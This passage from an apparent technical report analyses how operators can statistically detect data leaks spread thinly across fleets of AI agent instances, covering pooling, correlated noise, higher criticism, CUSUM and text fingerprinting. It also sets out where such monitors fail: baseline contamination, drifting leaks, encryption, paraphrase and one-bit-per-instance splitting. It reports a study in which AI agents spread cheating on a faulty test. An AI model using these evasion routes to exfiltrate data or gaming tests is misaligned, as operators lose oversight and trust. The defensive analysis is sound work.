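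ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, list other exceptions to the law. The watcher may be unsure of the normal statistics, a helper may add random noise, or the sender may know the state of the channel in advance. They also describe channels where a mixture of active signals looks exactly like silence. The equivalent in a fleet would be leaked data that replaces ordinary traffic instead of adding to it. The total volume would not change, so pooling volumes would not reveal the leak at any fleet size.

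### Instances that vary together

So far we have assumed that instances vary independently, which is unlikely in a real fleet. They often run the same model with similar instructions, receive updates on the same day and follow the same working hours. If a shared service fails, thousands of them may retry their uploads at once.

Let ρ be the correlation between the uploads of any two instances, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move in lockstep. The variance of the fleet's total has N terms of σ², one for each instance, and N(N−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fleet's average:

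σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

Only the second part shrinks as the fleet grows, so pooling can't reduce the noise in the average below √ρ·σ. The signal therefore can't exceed ε/(σ√ρ) standard deviations.

In the 5 GB example, a correlation of 0.01 between instances is enough to reduce the signal from ten sigma to about one, which is too weak to detect reliably. The average varies by about 0.5 MB from day to day, as much as each instance leaks. The 10,000 instances provide only as much evidence as 99 independent ones, and adding more barely helps. The table gives the shift in standard deviations when every instance leaks a tenth of its own standard deviation.

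| Instances | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |

As a rule of thumb, correlation starts to matter when ρ reaches about 1/N. For a fleet of 10,000 that is 0.0001, which is far too small to notice by comparing two instances, but the operator can measure it from the fleet's totals. The daily total in the example would vary by 500 MB if the instances were independent, and by about 5 GB if ρ were 0.01. A month of leak-free totals would easily be enough to detect that tenfold difference. The operator should make this check before relying on any figure that contains √N.

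#### Comparing with a control group

One remedy is to compare two groups of instances on the same day. Suppose 5,000 instances can read the sensitive data and another 5,000 do similar work without access to it. An update or a busy morning affects both groups, so subtracting their averages cancels the shared variation. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 MB. If the first group leaks 0.5 MB per instance, the difference moves by five standard deviations, even though ρ is still 0.01.

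A smaller control group uses fewer instances but makes the comparison noisier. With 1,000 instances as controls and the other 9,000 leaking, the signal is about three standard deviations. If a shared cause affects one group slightly more than the other, it doesn't fully cancel, and the remainder doesn't shrink as the groups grow. Randomly assigning tasks makes the groups alike, but the operator can do this only with tasks that don't need the sensitive data, and those tasks may not be typical.

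The control group also has to be free of the leak. Instructions planted on a popular web page could reach both groups, and the controls might then send out whatever else they had in their context. If both groups leaked the same amount, the difference between them would be zero.

The common shortcut of comparing each instance with the fleet's average for that day has the same problem. It removes the effect of every shared cause, including a leak spread evenly over the whole fleet.

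#### Subtracting what the operator can predict

Instead of using a control group, an operator can predict each day's uploads from known causes, such as the number of tasks, the hour, the software version and the size of the code changes, and test only the difference between predicted and measured uploads. If the prediction removes 99% of the shared variance in the example, ρ falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001 and the signal recovers to about seven standard deviations.

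*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses the radio equivalent. The watcher knows the public protocol, timing and calibration data, subtracts its best estimate of all public signals, and looks for a hidden transmission in the remainder. The amount that can be hidden still grows like √n, but the constant depends on the remainder's variance. In the paper's model, the hidden signal adds variance, so halving the remainder's variance halves the amount that can be hidden. An upload leak shifts the average instead, so the amount that can be hidden is proportional to the remainder's standard deviation.

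Two of their conditions apply directly to a fleet. One is that the subtraction must not remove part of the hidden signal. An operator who predicts uploads from the number of outgoing requests would break this condition if the leak created extra requests, because the prediction would rise with the leak. Predicting from the amount of work assigned would be safer, because the instances do not control it.

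The watcher must also know how variable the remainder is. If it stays uncertain about this however long it observes, the square-root limit may no longer apply, and the amount that can be hidden may grow in proportion to n. A fleet's operator can face this uncertainty when instances share causes that it hasn't recorded. Better predictions reduce the problem, but the operator can subtract only the effects of causes it has recorded.

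### A few very large uploads

The figures for the fleet's total also depend on extreme uploads being fairly rare. Real uploads often have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than a bell curve predicts. One instance's legitimate upload of a 5 GB dataset raises the total by as much as the whole leak in the example.

Ker ran into this problem in the picture experiments. The detector's errors had such heavy tails that the best-fitting curve had infinite variance, meaning that the measured variance never settles as more readings arrive. Averaging N readings still reduces the noise, but with Ker's curve it does so by a factor of N^0.38 instead of N^0.5. For 10,000 readings, that is a factor of about 33 rather than 100.

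Averaging was still generally better than counting positive readings in Ker's tests. The likelihood-ratio test looked likely to overtake averaging with enough pictures, because it gives extreme readings less weight when they are common in harmless pictures. Its accuracy hardly depends on how heavy the tails are, but the investigator needs to know their shape.

An operator can use simpler methods, such as capping each instance's measurement before adding it to the total, or counting how many instances exceed their own usual median. Both limit the influence of one large upload and keep the √N growth for a leak spread evenly across instances. However, they can hide a leak concentrated in a few instances, which calls for different tests.

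### A baseline that moves

All of these calculations compare today's uploads with a normal level that the operator already knows. That level is easy to estimate if it doesn't change. With 30 clean days of records and independent instances, the error in the estimated total is about 91 MB, which reduces the ten-sigma signal in the example only to 9.8 sigma.

However, a fleet's normal traffic can change. If the instances in the example upload 20 MB a day on average, growth of 2.5% adds as much traffic as the leak does. A new model that writes longer reports, or a new customer with larger files, could cause that much growth in a week. The resulting error in the operator's estimate of normal traffic is the same for every instance, so it doesn't cancel when the operator adds them up. If the operator is unsure of the average by 0.5 MB per instance, 5 GB a day can go unnoticed in a fleet of 10,000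 and 500 GB a day in a fleet of a million. The unnoticed total again grows in proportion to N, as it did without pooling.

Research on covert radio makes a similar distinction between noise that is unknown but steady and noise that keeps changing. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier result in which the watcher doesn't know the background noise level but can learn it by recording many quiet periods, so the sender is still limited to about √n bits. The paper then adds a jammer that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next. Other slots no longer reveal the noise level in the slot the sender uses, and the sender can send a number of bits proportional to n without being detected.

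Continually updating the baseline accounts for drift, but it also gradually absorbs a lasting leak. If the baseline is the average of the last 30 days, a leak that starts suddenly stands out at first. Each day of leaking then raises the baseline, and after 30 days the baseline fully includes the leak. A longer window keeps the leak visible for longer but produces more false alarms when the fleet's work changes. No setting can separate a leak from legitimate growth if both raise the average at the same pace. A control group helps because ordinary growth should affect it too.

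### A leak that was there from the start

If the leak began before the operator started collecting its baseline, the baseline already includes the extra 0.5 MB. Each day's difference from the baseline is then zero on average, so the comparison can't detect the leak, however many instances or days the operator pools. If the leak was active for only 10 of the 30 baseline days, the baseline is too high by a third of the leak, and the signal falls from ten standard deviations to between six and seven.

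Ker noticed the same problem from the investigator's side. The detector's readings were centred almost exactly on zero for the main set of photographs, with an average error of 0.00018, but for some other kinds of image, such as colour pictures that had never been compressed, the average error was often 0.005 or higher. No pooled test can distinguish an error of 0.005 from a hidden message that fills half a percent of every picture. The error is negligible on one picture but produces many false positives over thousands, and Ker concluded that removing it was the best way to improve pooled detection.

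Ker proposed two ways to handle an error of unknown size. The investigator can raise the alarm limit by the largest error that seems plausible, which means giving up on detecting any leak smaller than that. Alternatively, the test can treat the normal level as unknown and look for separate clusters of readings. This works when only some of the pictures contain hidden data, but not when all of them contain the same amount.

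Where possible, it is better to measure the normal level on material known to be clean. In Ker's experiments, training the detector on clean pictures of the right type removed the error, but the correction varied with the source of the pictures, so a single calibration would not work for all of them. A fleet operator could use records from before the instances had access to the secret, or run typical tasks in a sealed environment with dummy data. The operator could also estimate how much each task should need to upload, for example from the size of the files a customer asked for.

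Old records go out of date as the fleet changes. Work in a sealed environment may differ from work for real customers, whose requests are less predictable than a prepared set of tasks. The environment may also be less sealed than the operator believes, as it was in OpenAI's security test.

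## What if only a few instances are leaking?

Pooling works best when every instance leaks, because clean instances add noise to the total but no signal. If only k of the N instances leak, and each leaking instance's uploads rise by μ standard deviations, the fleet's total rises by kμ/√N of its own standard deviations.

Suppose 40 of the 10,000 busier instances each leak 12.5 MB a day, or 2.5 of a single instance's standard deviations. Their combined 500 MB raises the fleet's daily total by only 40 × 2.5 / 100 = 1 of the fleet's standard deviations. The individual leaks don't stand out either, because on an ordinary day the most unusual of 10,000 clean instances is almost four standard deviations above its own average.

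The leak is easier to detect by counting the instances that are fairly unusual. On a clean day, about 2.3 instances exceed their averages by more than 3.5σ. A leaking instance passes that mark if ordinary variation adds at least one standard deviation to its leak, which happens about one time in six, so the expected count rises to 8.7.

The table compares three tests, each with its limit set to give about one false alarm a year.

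| Test | Limit | Days on which it catches the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet's total | 2.8 standard deviations | 4% |
| Largest single value | 5.0σ | 22% |
| Number of instances above 3.5σ | 8 or more | 65% |

These figures assume that instances behave independently and that their uploads are normally distributed with known averages. Correlated noise makes the count of instances above 3.5σ less reliable, as well as the total, because a software update that raises uploads across the fleet also pushes more instances past that threshold.

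### Higher criticism

The operator would not know in advance that 3.5σ is a good cut-off for this leak. *Higher criticism* is a statistic that tries many cut-offs and keeps the strongest result. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the name to a story that the statistician John Tukey told students. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

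Tukey's remedy was to measure how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin extended this to a whole range of significance levels. Each instance first gets a *p-value*, the probability that a clean instance would upload at least as much as this one did. The operator sorts the p-values from the smallest, p₁, to the largest, and calculates

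HC = max over i of √N · (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where i usually runs up to half of N. If all the instances are clean, about a share pᵢ of them should have p-values of pᵢ or less. The actual share is i/N, and the formula compares the two.

In the example, the average score depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Expected above it, clean day | Expected above it, with the leak | Average score |
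|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6σ (the 5% level) | 500 | 530 | 1.4 |
| 2.5σ | 62 | 82 | 2.5 |
| 3.0σ | 13.5 | 25.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.5σ | 2.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Scores at even higher cut-offs are erratic because they depend on one or two instances. On about one clean day in 30, some instance exceeds 4.5σ by chance, which alone gives a score above 5. Donoho and Jin therefore suggest a variant, HC⁺, that ignores p-values smaller than 1/N. In the simulations in their 2014 paper, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, which covered between 1,000 and 125,000 tests, the limit had to be about 10 for the original statistic and about 4 for HC⁺ to give a false alarm one time in 100.

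A limit of 4.3 on HC⁺ gives a false alarm about one time in 200, and the limit needed for that rate hardly changes with fleet size. At that limit, HC⁺ would catch the example leak on at least half of all days.

These limits depend on accurate p-values. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin tested 3,571 genes in a group of leukaemia patients and found a score of 6.1. If the measurements followed a bell curve, the probability of a score that high arising by chance would be about one in 20,000. When they estimated the probability from shuffled copies of the real data, it was about one in 100.

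A fleet operator can reduce this problem by counting how many instances exceeded each cut-off on past clean days. If uploads followed a bell curve, thirty days of readings from 10,000 instances would include about 70 above 3.5σ, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 12%. Heavy tails would produce more of these readings, and the operator would have to raise the limit accordingly.

### How weak a leak can any test detect?

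The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out where detection becomes impossible, and Donoho and Jin restated the result in a convenient form. Let the share of leaking instances be N^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, so that larger values of β mean fewer leaking instances. Let each leak shift its instance by √(2r·log N) standard deviations, where r measures the strength of the leak and log is the natural logarithm. A test can detect the leak reliably in a large enough fleet if r is greater than

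- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1−β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

This limit is called the *detection boundary*. For 10,000 instances, the first formula applies when 10 to 100 are leaking, and the second when fewer than 10 are. With more than 100, the total starts to be useful.

Below the boundary, no test can reliably detect the leak. As the fleet grows, even a likelihood-ratio test designed by someone who knows how many instances leak, and how much, does little better than guessing. The operator would need stronger evidence, such as more days of data or a different kind of measurement.

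Above the boundary, higher criticism succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, and it can be run without knowing how many instances are leaking or how much each one leaks. A test based on the largest value matches higher criticism only when β is at least ¾. When β is smaller, more instances leak, and the best evidence usually comes from instances that are unusual but not extreme.

Donoho and Jin found that the best cut-off for detecting weak leaks is twice the size of the shift. Few leaking instances exceed a cut-off that high, but it excludes an even larger fraction of clean ones, so leaking instances make up a larger share of those that remain.

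The 2014 review's simulation shifted 1,000 of a million measurements by two standard deviations. That would move the total by only two of its own standard deviations, but over 100 repetitions the higher-criticism scores with and without the shift were well separated.

The boundary describes very large fleets and is optimistic for real ones. For 40 leaking instances among 10,000, the boundary is a shift of about 1.4σ, but a shift of that size gives an average score below 1 at every cut-off. Donoho and Jin acknowledge the problem, having calculated that for one weak signal on the detectable side of the boundary, even ten billion measurements would give an average score of only 2.3. That is slightly below the level higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

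### Detecting a leak without knowing who is leaking

An alarm from higher criticism means the fleet as a whole looks wrong, but it does not prove that any particular instance is leaking. In the example, the 8.7 instances above 3.5σ include about 6 of the 40 leaking ones. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5σ catches 20 of the 40, but also flags 62 clean instances.

To identify most of the leaking instances without flagging a larger number of clean ones, the operator needs a cut-off that most leaking instances exceed and few clean ones do. In Donoho and Jin's notation, about N^(1−q) clean instances exceed a cut-off of √(2q·log N), ignoring slowly changing factors. They are fewer than the N^(1−β) leaking instances only if q is greater than β. Most leaking instances exceed the cut-off only if r is greater than q. Identification therefore requires r to be greater than β, a much stronger leak than detection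 requires.

| Leaking instances among 10,000 | Smallest shift higher criticism can detect | Smallest shift the largest value can detect | Smallest shift that identifies most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4σ | 1.6σ | 3.3σ |
| 10 | 2.1σ | 2.1σ | 3.7σ |
| 3 | 2.8σ | 2.8σ | 4.0σ |

These are again theoretical minimums for large fleets. The example's shift of 2.5σ is large enough to detect that some instances are leaking, but too small to identify most of the 40 leaking instances.

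Partial identification can still be useful. About a quarter of the 82 instances above 2.5σ are leaking, compared with one in 250 in the whole fleet, so staff would find far more leaks by reading those 82 transcripts than by reading 82 chosen at random. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) uses higher criticism itself to choose the suspects. After an alarm, the method selects everything beyond the cut-off that gave the highest score.

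### Testing 10,000 instances every day

To identify which instances are leaking, an operator has to test each one. Testing 10,000 instances daily means 3.65 million tests a year. A 3σ limit would produce 13 or 14 false alarms a day, or about 4,900 a year. To expect only one false alarm a year, the operator has to raise the limit to 5.0σ. An instance leaking 2.5σ a day would then cross the limit on only 0.6% of days.

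The operator can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged instances that are clean, instead of trying to avoid nearly all false alarms. Under the usual method, the p-value threshold loosens as more instances stand out. If the operator accepts a rate of 10%, a single instance has to reach about 4.3σ to be flagged, but if ten stand out, each needs to reach only 3.7σ.

This rule would still flag at least one instance on about one in ten days without a leak. During the example leak, it would flag at least one instance on at least four in five days, but usually only a few of the 40. As a test of whether anything is leaking, it has the same theoretical detection boundary as a test based on the largest single value, according to Donoho and Jin.

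Monitoring also continues indefinitely, so any detector with a fixed average time between false alarms will eventually raise one. A guarantee of "a 1% chance of any false alarm" is therefore meaningless without a time limit. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes measures called "error over patience", which relate the number or share of errors to how long monitoring has lasted. For a fleet, operators can do the practical equivalent by deciding how many false alarms staff can investigate each month and dividing that number among the tests.

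### Adding up evidence over several days

If the same instances keep leaking, each new day adds evidence. A standard method for accumulating it is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which was developed for factory quality control. The operator keeps a running score for each instance. Each day, the operator calculates how many times more likely that day's upload would be with a leak than without one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. If the score becomes negative, it is reset to zero. If it passes a limit b, it triggers an alarm.

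For a leak of μ standard deviations, an upload that is x standard deviations above normal adds μx − μ²/2 to the score. On average, the score falls by μ²/2 on a clean day and rises by the same amount on a leaking day. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b.

If the operator sets the CUSUM's limit, b, to 15.1, they can expect at most about one false alarm a year among 10,000 instances. A leak of 2.5σ adds an average of 3.1 a day to an instance's CUSUM, so each leaking instance reaches the limit in about five days. The CUSUM can identify most of the 40 leaking instances, which a single day's data could not, but they leak about 2.5 GB in the meantime. A leak of 0.1σ adds 0.005 a day and would take over eight years to reach the limit.

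#### Combining the running scores

The operator can detect weaker leaks by combining the scores of many instances. In *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, Mei (2010) proposed adding up every instance's CUSUM score and raising an alarm when the sum passes a limit. As false alarms become very rare, this method's detection delay approaches the shortest possible, whichever instances are leaking. But with a realistic limit, the clean instances' scores still add noise to the sum.

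Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce that noise by assuming that only a fraction p₀ of the data streams has changed. Their method gives little weight to streams with weak evidence and nearly full weight to those with strong evidence. In simulations of 100 streams, they compared it with Mei's sum and with the largest single value, setting each test to give a false alarm every 5,000 time steps on average. The table shows the average delay, in time steps, when the affected streams shift by one standard deviation. Their method assumes p₀ = 0.1 throughout.

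| Streams affected | Largest value | Mei's sum | Xie and Siegmund's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 of 100 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 of 100 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 of 100 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| All 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Tracking only the largest value across all streams works best when one stream changes and worst when many do. Xie and Siegmund's method assumes that 10% of streams are affected, and it is never far from the best even though that assumption is often wrong. They also tried running two versions at once, one tuned for few affected streams and the other for many. With 2 of 400 streams affected, this cut the detection delay from 27.1 steps to 22.9. Halme and Koivunen compared six older and newer methods and also found that the best choice depends on how many streams change.

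Gong and colleagues avoid guessing how many instances are leaking by calculating a CUSUM for each stream, converting it to a p-value, and applying higher criticism to the p-values at every time step. They proved that as the number of independent, normally distributed streams grows, the detection delay reaches the theoretical minimum. When the variance stays the same, that minimum is the height of the detection boundary divided by r, rounded up to a whole number of time steps.

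Adding up t days of a steady leak makes it √t times larger relative to the noise, which multiplies r by t. A 1σ leak from the same 40 instances is therefore as easy to detect after about six days as a 2.5σ leak is after one day. The theoretical minimum for detecting the 1σ leak is two days, another sign that the large-fleet formulas are optimistic for 10,000 instances.

All of these methods need streams that last. An AI agent instance may exist for only one session, so the operator would have to keep the running score for something more permanent, such as an account, a customer or a recurring job. The leak also has to stay in the same streams. Donoho and Jin describe a similar problem with covert radio signals that change frequency at random, so no single frequency ever looks clearly suspicious. If a leak moves between instances in this way, the operator can still add up the fleet's daily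 higher-criticism scores, but cannot accumulate evidence against any one instance.

### Comparing instances with each other

The methods so far need a model of normal behaviour. Ker, whose work on hidden data in pictures introduced the square-root law, later worked with Tomáš Pevný on finding one guilty person among many innocent ones without such a model. *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (Ker and Pevný, 2012) used up to 200 photographs from each of up to 4,000 people on a social network. The project's final report, *Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevny, 2014), describes the method and later results.

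In each experiment, the researchers chose a group of people at random, used 100 pictures from each and hid data in one person's pictures. The detector converted every picture into 274 measurements that respond to hidden data but depend little on the picture's content. It then calculated a distance between each pair of people from their full sets of measurements.

The detector ranked the suspects by *local outlier factor*, which compares how far a person is from their nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours are from their own nearest neighbours. People with unusual cameras often have neighbours who are also spread out, so being far from the centre of the group does not necessarily make them look suspicious.

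The researchers repeated each experiment 500 times and recorded the guilty person's average rank, where 1 is perfect. The detector identified the guilty person in groups of 100, 400 and 1,600 people once the hidden data exceeded about 0.15 bits per usable number in the image file.

Smaller amounts were harder to find. At 0.1 bits and with 100 people, random guessing would give the guilty person an average rank of 50.5. A newer detector started with 7,850 measurements per picture and used examples of hidden data to reduce them to a few useful combinations. The guilty person's average rank was between 1.1 and 2.1 when the examples came from the hiding program that person used, and between 1.1 and 25.9 when they came from a different program.

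In a fleet, accounts or instances would replace the people, and their uploads would replace the pictures. The method is appealing because clean instances provide the baseline, which stays current when an update affects every instance. But these experiments always had exactly one guilty person, and a ranking puts someone first even when everyone is innocent, so the average ranks do not give a false-positive rate. Pevny names differences between people's cameras and images as the main cause of false accusations, and differences between agents' work would probably cause the same problem.

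The method could also fail if many instances leak in the same way. The main experiments compared each person with their ten nearest neighbours. If 40 leaking instances closely resembled each other, each one's ten nearest neighbours could also be leaking, and none of the 40 would look isolated.

### Do leaking instances cluster?

If the leaking instances have something in common, such as belonging to the same team, the operator can test each group's total. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 instances leak 1σ each. The fleet's total moves by 0.4 standard deviations, and the expected number of instances above 3.5σ rises by about a quarter of an instance, so both tests are nearly useless. But if all 40 belong to the same team of 100, that team's total moves by 40/√100 = 4 standard deviations. With 100 teams to test every day, a limit of 4.0σ gives about one false alarm a year and catches this leak on half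 of the days.

Trying ten different ways of dividing the fleet into 100 groups would produce 1,000 tests a day, which raises the necessary limit only from 4.0σ to 4.5σ. The gain depends on choosing a grouping that puts many of the leaking instances in the same group. If the 40 instances were spread evenly over the teams, each team's total would move by only 0.04 standard deviations.

An experiment on cheating gives some reason to expect leaking instances to occur in clusters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents and gave them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others were planted to be always honest.

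Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end.

Vaid studied cheating rather than leaks. The agents could copy a working cheat from a neighbour's code, whereas an agent that leaks data might leave nothing for others to copy. Cheating also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The network experiment used only one OpenAI model, and in a separate experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

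The result does suggest grouping instances by whose work they can see, and these groups may differ from the official teams. In half of the networks, Vaid shuffled the links so that an agent's neighbours were rarely each other's neighbours. Cheating reached 34% of agents in those networks and 26% in the tightly clustered ones, although the experiment was too small to establish a difference. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from separate workloads, but a shared message board connected them.

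How the operator should group instances depends on what caused the leak. If the cause was hidden instructions on a web page, the operator should group the instances that read that page, even if they had no contact with each other.

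## Can the pieces be recognised as parts of one secret?

Choosing the right group makes a small rise in volume easier to detect, but a stolen encryption key barely changes the volume. An operator that knows what material it is protecting can look for it in what its instances send.

Researchers use "fingerprinting" for three ways of doing this. A monitor can compute short values from a protected document and look for the same values in outgoing data. An operator can give each instance a slightly different copy of the document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the instance that leaked it. Or a company can hide a pattern in everything its model writes, and later test whether a rival's model learned from that text. Strictly, only the computed values are *fingerprints*. The planted differences are *marks*, and the hidden pattern is a *watermark*.

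### Matching passages

The simplest fingerprint is a *hash* of a whole file, a number of fixed length computed from its contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so this method finds only exact copies. To recognise fragments, a monitor cuts the text into short overlapping pieces and hashes each one. Cutting "passwords" into pieces of five letters gives "passw", "asswo", "sswor", "sword" and "words". *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which the organisation stores the hashes of its confidential documents in a database. The monitor then hashes each outgoing text the same way and looks up which documents share its hashes.

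Many systems use *Rabin fingerprints*. The method treats the bits of a piece as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial that has no factors, and keeps the remainder as the fingerprint. *SAIC* (2017) explains that two different pieces are very unlikely to share a fingerprint if the remainder is long enough. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so a computer can quickly get each fingerprint from the previous one by removing the character dropped from the front and adding the new one at the end.

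A new piece starts at almost every character, so an index of all the hashes can be larger than the documents. Storing every 50th hash doesn't work, because one inserted character shifts all the later positions. Storing only hashes divisible by 50 survives insertions but leaves gaps. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken tried this on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of over 29,900 characters with no stored hash.

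Their own method, winnowing, slides a window along the sequence of hashes and stores the smallest hash in each window. Neighbouring windows usually share the same smallest hash, so with windows of w hashes, the method stores only about 2/(w+1) of all the hashes. If the pieces are k characters long, any copied passage of at least w + k − 1 characters contains a complete window, so it always produces a match. With pieces of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes, the index holds about 2% of the hashes, and the method finds every word-for-word passage of at least 149 characters. It may miss shorter passages, and it can't match any under 50 characters.

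That minimum length matters when each instance sends only a little data. An operator protecting one 100 MB repository could skip winnowing and store every hash, which would take about 800 MB at 8 bytes per hash.

Shu and Yao (2013), in *Data Leak Detection as a Service*, measured how well matching separates leaks from ordinary traffic. They invented 20,000 financial records, with names, social security numbers and card details, and uploaded them unencrypted. Their monitor cut each network packet into 8-byte pieces and counted the matches. Each packet's score was this count divided by the number of pieces in the packet or in the document, whichever was smaller. All 651 packets that carried records scored above 0.9. The average score was 0.000005 for half an hour of web browsing by each of 20 people, and 0.0018 for 517,424 emails from the energy company Enron. No harmless packet or email scored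 above 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged every packet that carried records and no harmless traffic.

### Adding up the matches

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 coding agents each send a message containing 10 passages, picked at random, from a protected document of 10,000 passages, along with 490 passages of ordinary text. The stolen passages make up 2% of each message and 0.1% of the document, so no message reaches the 5% limit. Without the ordinary text, each message would score close to 100% under Shu and Yao's formula.

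A fleet monitor can list every passage that has left through any instance. Each of the 1,000 agents has a 99.9% chance of not sending a particular passage, so the chance that none of them sends it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and on average about 63% of the document has left.

| Agents that have sent their share | Largest match in any message | Share of the document covered by all of them |
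|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1% |
| 52 | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 95% |

If the monitor applies the 5% limit to the combined coverage, it raises an alarm after about 52 agents have sent their passages. Better coordination would hardly change this. Agents that never duplicated each other's passages would reach the limit after 50, although 1,000 of them would be enough to leak the whole document.

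### What harmless traffic covers

Combining the matches also makes harmless traffic look more like a leak. Shu and Yao used 32-bit fingerprints, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, so chance matches hardly matter in something as small as a packet. But the invented coding fleet uploads 20 GB a day, or about 20 billion overlapping pieces. If those pieces were all different, each stored fingerprint would match nearly five of them by chance on average, and the combined coverage would reach 99% on a day without any leak. If only a tenth of the pieces were different, it would still reach 37%.

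Longer fingerprints make chance matches rare. With 64 bits and 10,000 stored values, the fleet would produce about one in 250 years. Schleimer and colleagues used 64 bits for a similar reason, because their web pages produced nearly two billion hashes.

The pieces also have to be longer than Shu and Yao's. Many innocent messages contain the word "because" with a space before it, which is already 8 bytes. Pieces of 50 characters are much more distinctive. When Schleimer and colleagues applied winnowing to 20,000 web pages, 82% of the stored fingerprints occurred only once and 14% occurred twice. But one string occurred 3,270 times, and the most common strings included text from website menus.

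An operator can remove such common text by indexing ordinary documents as well as secret ones and ignoring any text that appears in both. The 2022 survey *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* lists a method that indexes both kinds of document, and cites the amount of indexing required as its drawback.

Instances that have good reason to send parts of the document are harder to allow for. If each of the 10,000 agents legitimately quotes one random passage a day, the combined coverage is also 63%. Real quotations probably cluster on a few popular passages, which would lower the figure, but the operator has to measure coverage on days without a leak before choosing a limit. The method works best for material that few instances need to send, such as an unreleased financial report. For a repository that agents edit all day, the operator would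 have to exclude uploads to where the repository is normally stored.

A monitor can also look for repeated text without a list of secrets. According to *SAIC*, two earlier systems, Earlybird and Autograph, used Rabin fingerprints to find strings shared by many network connections, which can be a sign of a spreading computer worm. In a fleet, this approach could find a planted instruction that agents copy to each other, or a fixed prompt like the one in Alibaba's requests. It is much less useful against a divided document, because most agents send different passages.

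### When the text no longer matches

Encryption and compression defeat matching completely because both change all the bytes. Shu and Yao therefore limited their method to accidental leaks in unencrypted traffic and left malicious leaks to software on the sender's computer. An operator of AI agents can often check earlier than a network monitor, since a tool call contains the text before the network connection encrypts it. But if the agent first runs a program that encrypts the file, the tool call contains only a command and a file name, and the operator has to treat the command as the warning sign.

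Small edits do less harm to matching than paraphrase or translation, which leaves almost no long stretch of text intact, but the harm depends on where the edits fall. In Shu and Yao's tests, the blogging software WordPress replaced every space with a plus sign, which broke many pieces at once and lowered the scores. Matching worked well on a wiki that added formatting around the text but left long stretches intact.

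Agents routinely paraphrase as they work. Azarafrooz describes "semantic laundering", in which a secret value enters the system in a configuration file, a later session summarises it in a weekly digest, and another session attaches the digest to a status update for someone outside. A fingerprint of the value can still match if the digest repeats the value exactly, but if the digest only describes the file's contents, there is nothing to match and no record connects the digest with the protected file.

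The operator could keep a record of where text came from by labelling everything a session writes with the sources it read. But a session that reads 50 files to write one paragraph passes on 50 labels, and after a few rounds of sessions reading each other's output, most of the company's documents might carry a label for something secret. Comparing texts by meaning instead of wording requires a monitor that can read them.

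Very short secrets need separate treatment. A 32-byte key is shorter than a 50-character piece, so the operator has to store a fingerprint of the whole key in each format that software usually uses for it. This catches a key sent in one message, but if 256 instances send one bit each, no message contains anything a fingerprint could match.

### The index as a target

To look for secrets, the operator has to keep an index of values derived from them in a monitoring system, perhaps one that another company runs. A thief who steals the index can't read the documents from it directly, but can test guesses. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a computer could hash every possible social security number in seconds and check which ones are in the index. Long passages of unpredictable text are much harder to guess.

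Shu and Yao designed *fuzzy fingerprints* for organisations that don't fully trust the company monitoring them. Before handing over the fingerprints, the data's owner replaces the last few bits of each one with random bits. The monitoring company reports all traffic that matches the remaining bits, and the owner checks it against the true fingerprints to discard false matches. If K different values in the traffic match each fuzzy fingerprint, the company has at most a one in K chance of picking out the secret. This limit assumes the K values are equally plausible, but a card number may be easy to spot among fragments of web pages. The accuracy figures from the financial records and the emails come from tests without the random bits.

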